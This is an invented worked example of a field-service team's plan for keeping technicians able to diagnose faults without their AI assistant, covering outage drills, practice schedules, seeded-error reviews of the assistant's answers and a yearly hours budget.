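The plan below is for an imaginary field-service team, and all its numbers are invented. Each of the 40 technicians works 44 weeks of 40 hours, so the team works 70,400 hours a year and about 34 people are on duty on a typical day. A repair takes 2 hours with the assistant and 2.4 hours without it. Over 35,200 repairs a year, the assistant saves about 14,000 hours.

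To decide how many technicians must be able to diagnose unaided, the manager plans for a four-hour outage in which 20 urgent repairs come in. A technician working unaided finishes about 1.7 repairs in that time, so 12 could handle all 20. To allow for absences, the manager keeps 18 technicians practised at unaided diagnosis, about 15 of whom are normally on duty. During an outage, the other technicians do servicing and simpler repairs, and tag any machine they can't diagnose.

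**Unaided baseline.** Before getting the assistant, every technician diagnoses three faults on a training machine with only the printed manual. The 40 technicians get 90 of the 120 diagnoses right, or 75%. Chance could move that team score by about 8 percentage points either way, which is accurate enough to be useful. Three faults are too few to judge each technician, however. If all 40 were equally skilled, about 17 would still get all three right and about six would get no more than one. The manager therefore chooses the 18 by experience and location.

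Half the team gets one set of faults and half gets another, and they swap sets when the manager repeats the test a year later. A fall of more than about 11 points would then be hard to explain by chance.

**Minimum standard.** The 18 technicians must diagnose at least 80% of practice faults correctly, so that no more than about four of the 20 urgent machines get a wrong first diagnosis. If they score below 80% over several rounds, they practise monthly until they reach it again. Every technician must also be able to make a machine safe without looking up the steps.

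**Practice schedule.** Each of the 18 works through one practice fault a quarter. The interval is a guess, and the manager will adjust it as scores come in. Once a week, all 40 write down a likely cause and a first test before they open the assistant. The six people who join each year diagnose ten faults unaided before they get access to the assistant.

Twice a year, each technician reviews ten sample answers from the assistant, three of which contain a planted error. The team's target is to catch at least 80% of the errors and reject no more than 10% of the correct answers. If the assistant gives 5,000 safety settings a year and 1% are wrong, a team that catches 80% of the errors will miss 10 a year, compared with 25 for a team that catches half.

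Ten wrong pressures could still be too many, and people are probably more careful in a test than at work. The manager could have the assistant show the manual page and the serial numbers it covers, instead of giving the pressure.

One morning a year, the manager runs an outage drill by switching the assistant off for four hours without warning the technicians. The team finishes about 57 repairs instead of 68 and needs about 23 hours of work to catch up. Observers note whether each delay came from a missing document, too few people or a technician who didn't know what to do, because each problem needs a different remedy.

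| Item | How the hours add up | Hours in the first year |
|---|---|---|
| Unaided baseline | 40 people × 3 hours, plus 60 hours for assessors | 180 |
| Quarterly practice | 18 people × 4 sessions × 1.5 hours, plus 18 hours for an instructor | 126 |
| Weekly first diagnosis | 40 people × 44 weeks × 5 minutes | 147 |
| Unaided cases for new staff | 6 people × 10 hours, plus 30 hours for a mentor | 90 |
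| Seeded errors and making a machine safe | 40 people × 2 sessions × 1 hour, plus 20 hours to prepare | 100 |
| Four-hour drill | 23 hours to catch up, 17 for discussion, 5 for re-checks, 15 to prepare | 60 |
| Updating the offline manuals | 12 months × 4 hours | 48 |
| Total | | 751 |

The plan takes about 1% of the team's working time, or 5% of the time the assistant saves. It is unlikely to save as many hours as it uses. If an outage left all 34 technicians on duty idle for two days, the team would lose 544 hours, which is less than the plan takes in a year. The manager has to justify the plan by the urgent machines that technicians can still repair without the assistant and the dangerous settings they catch. A team whose repairs can all wait a few days could drop the quarterly practice, but it would still need the seeded errors and the offline manuals.
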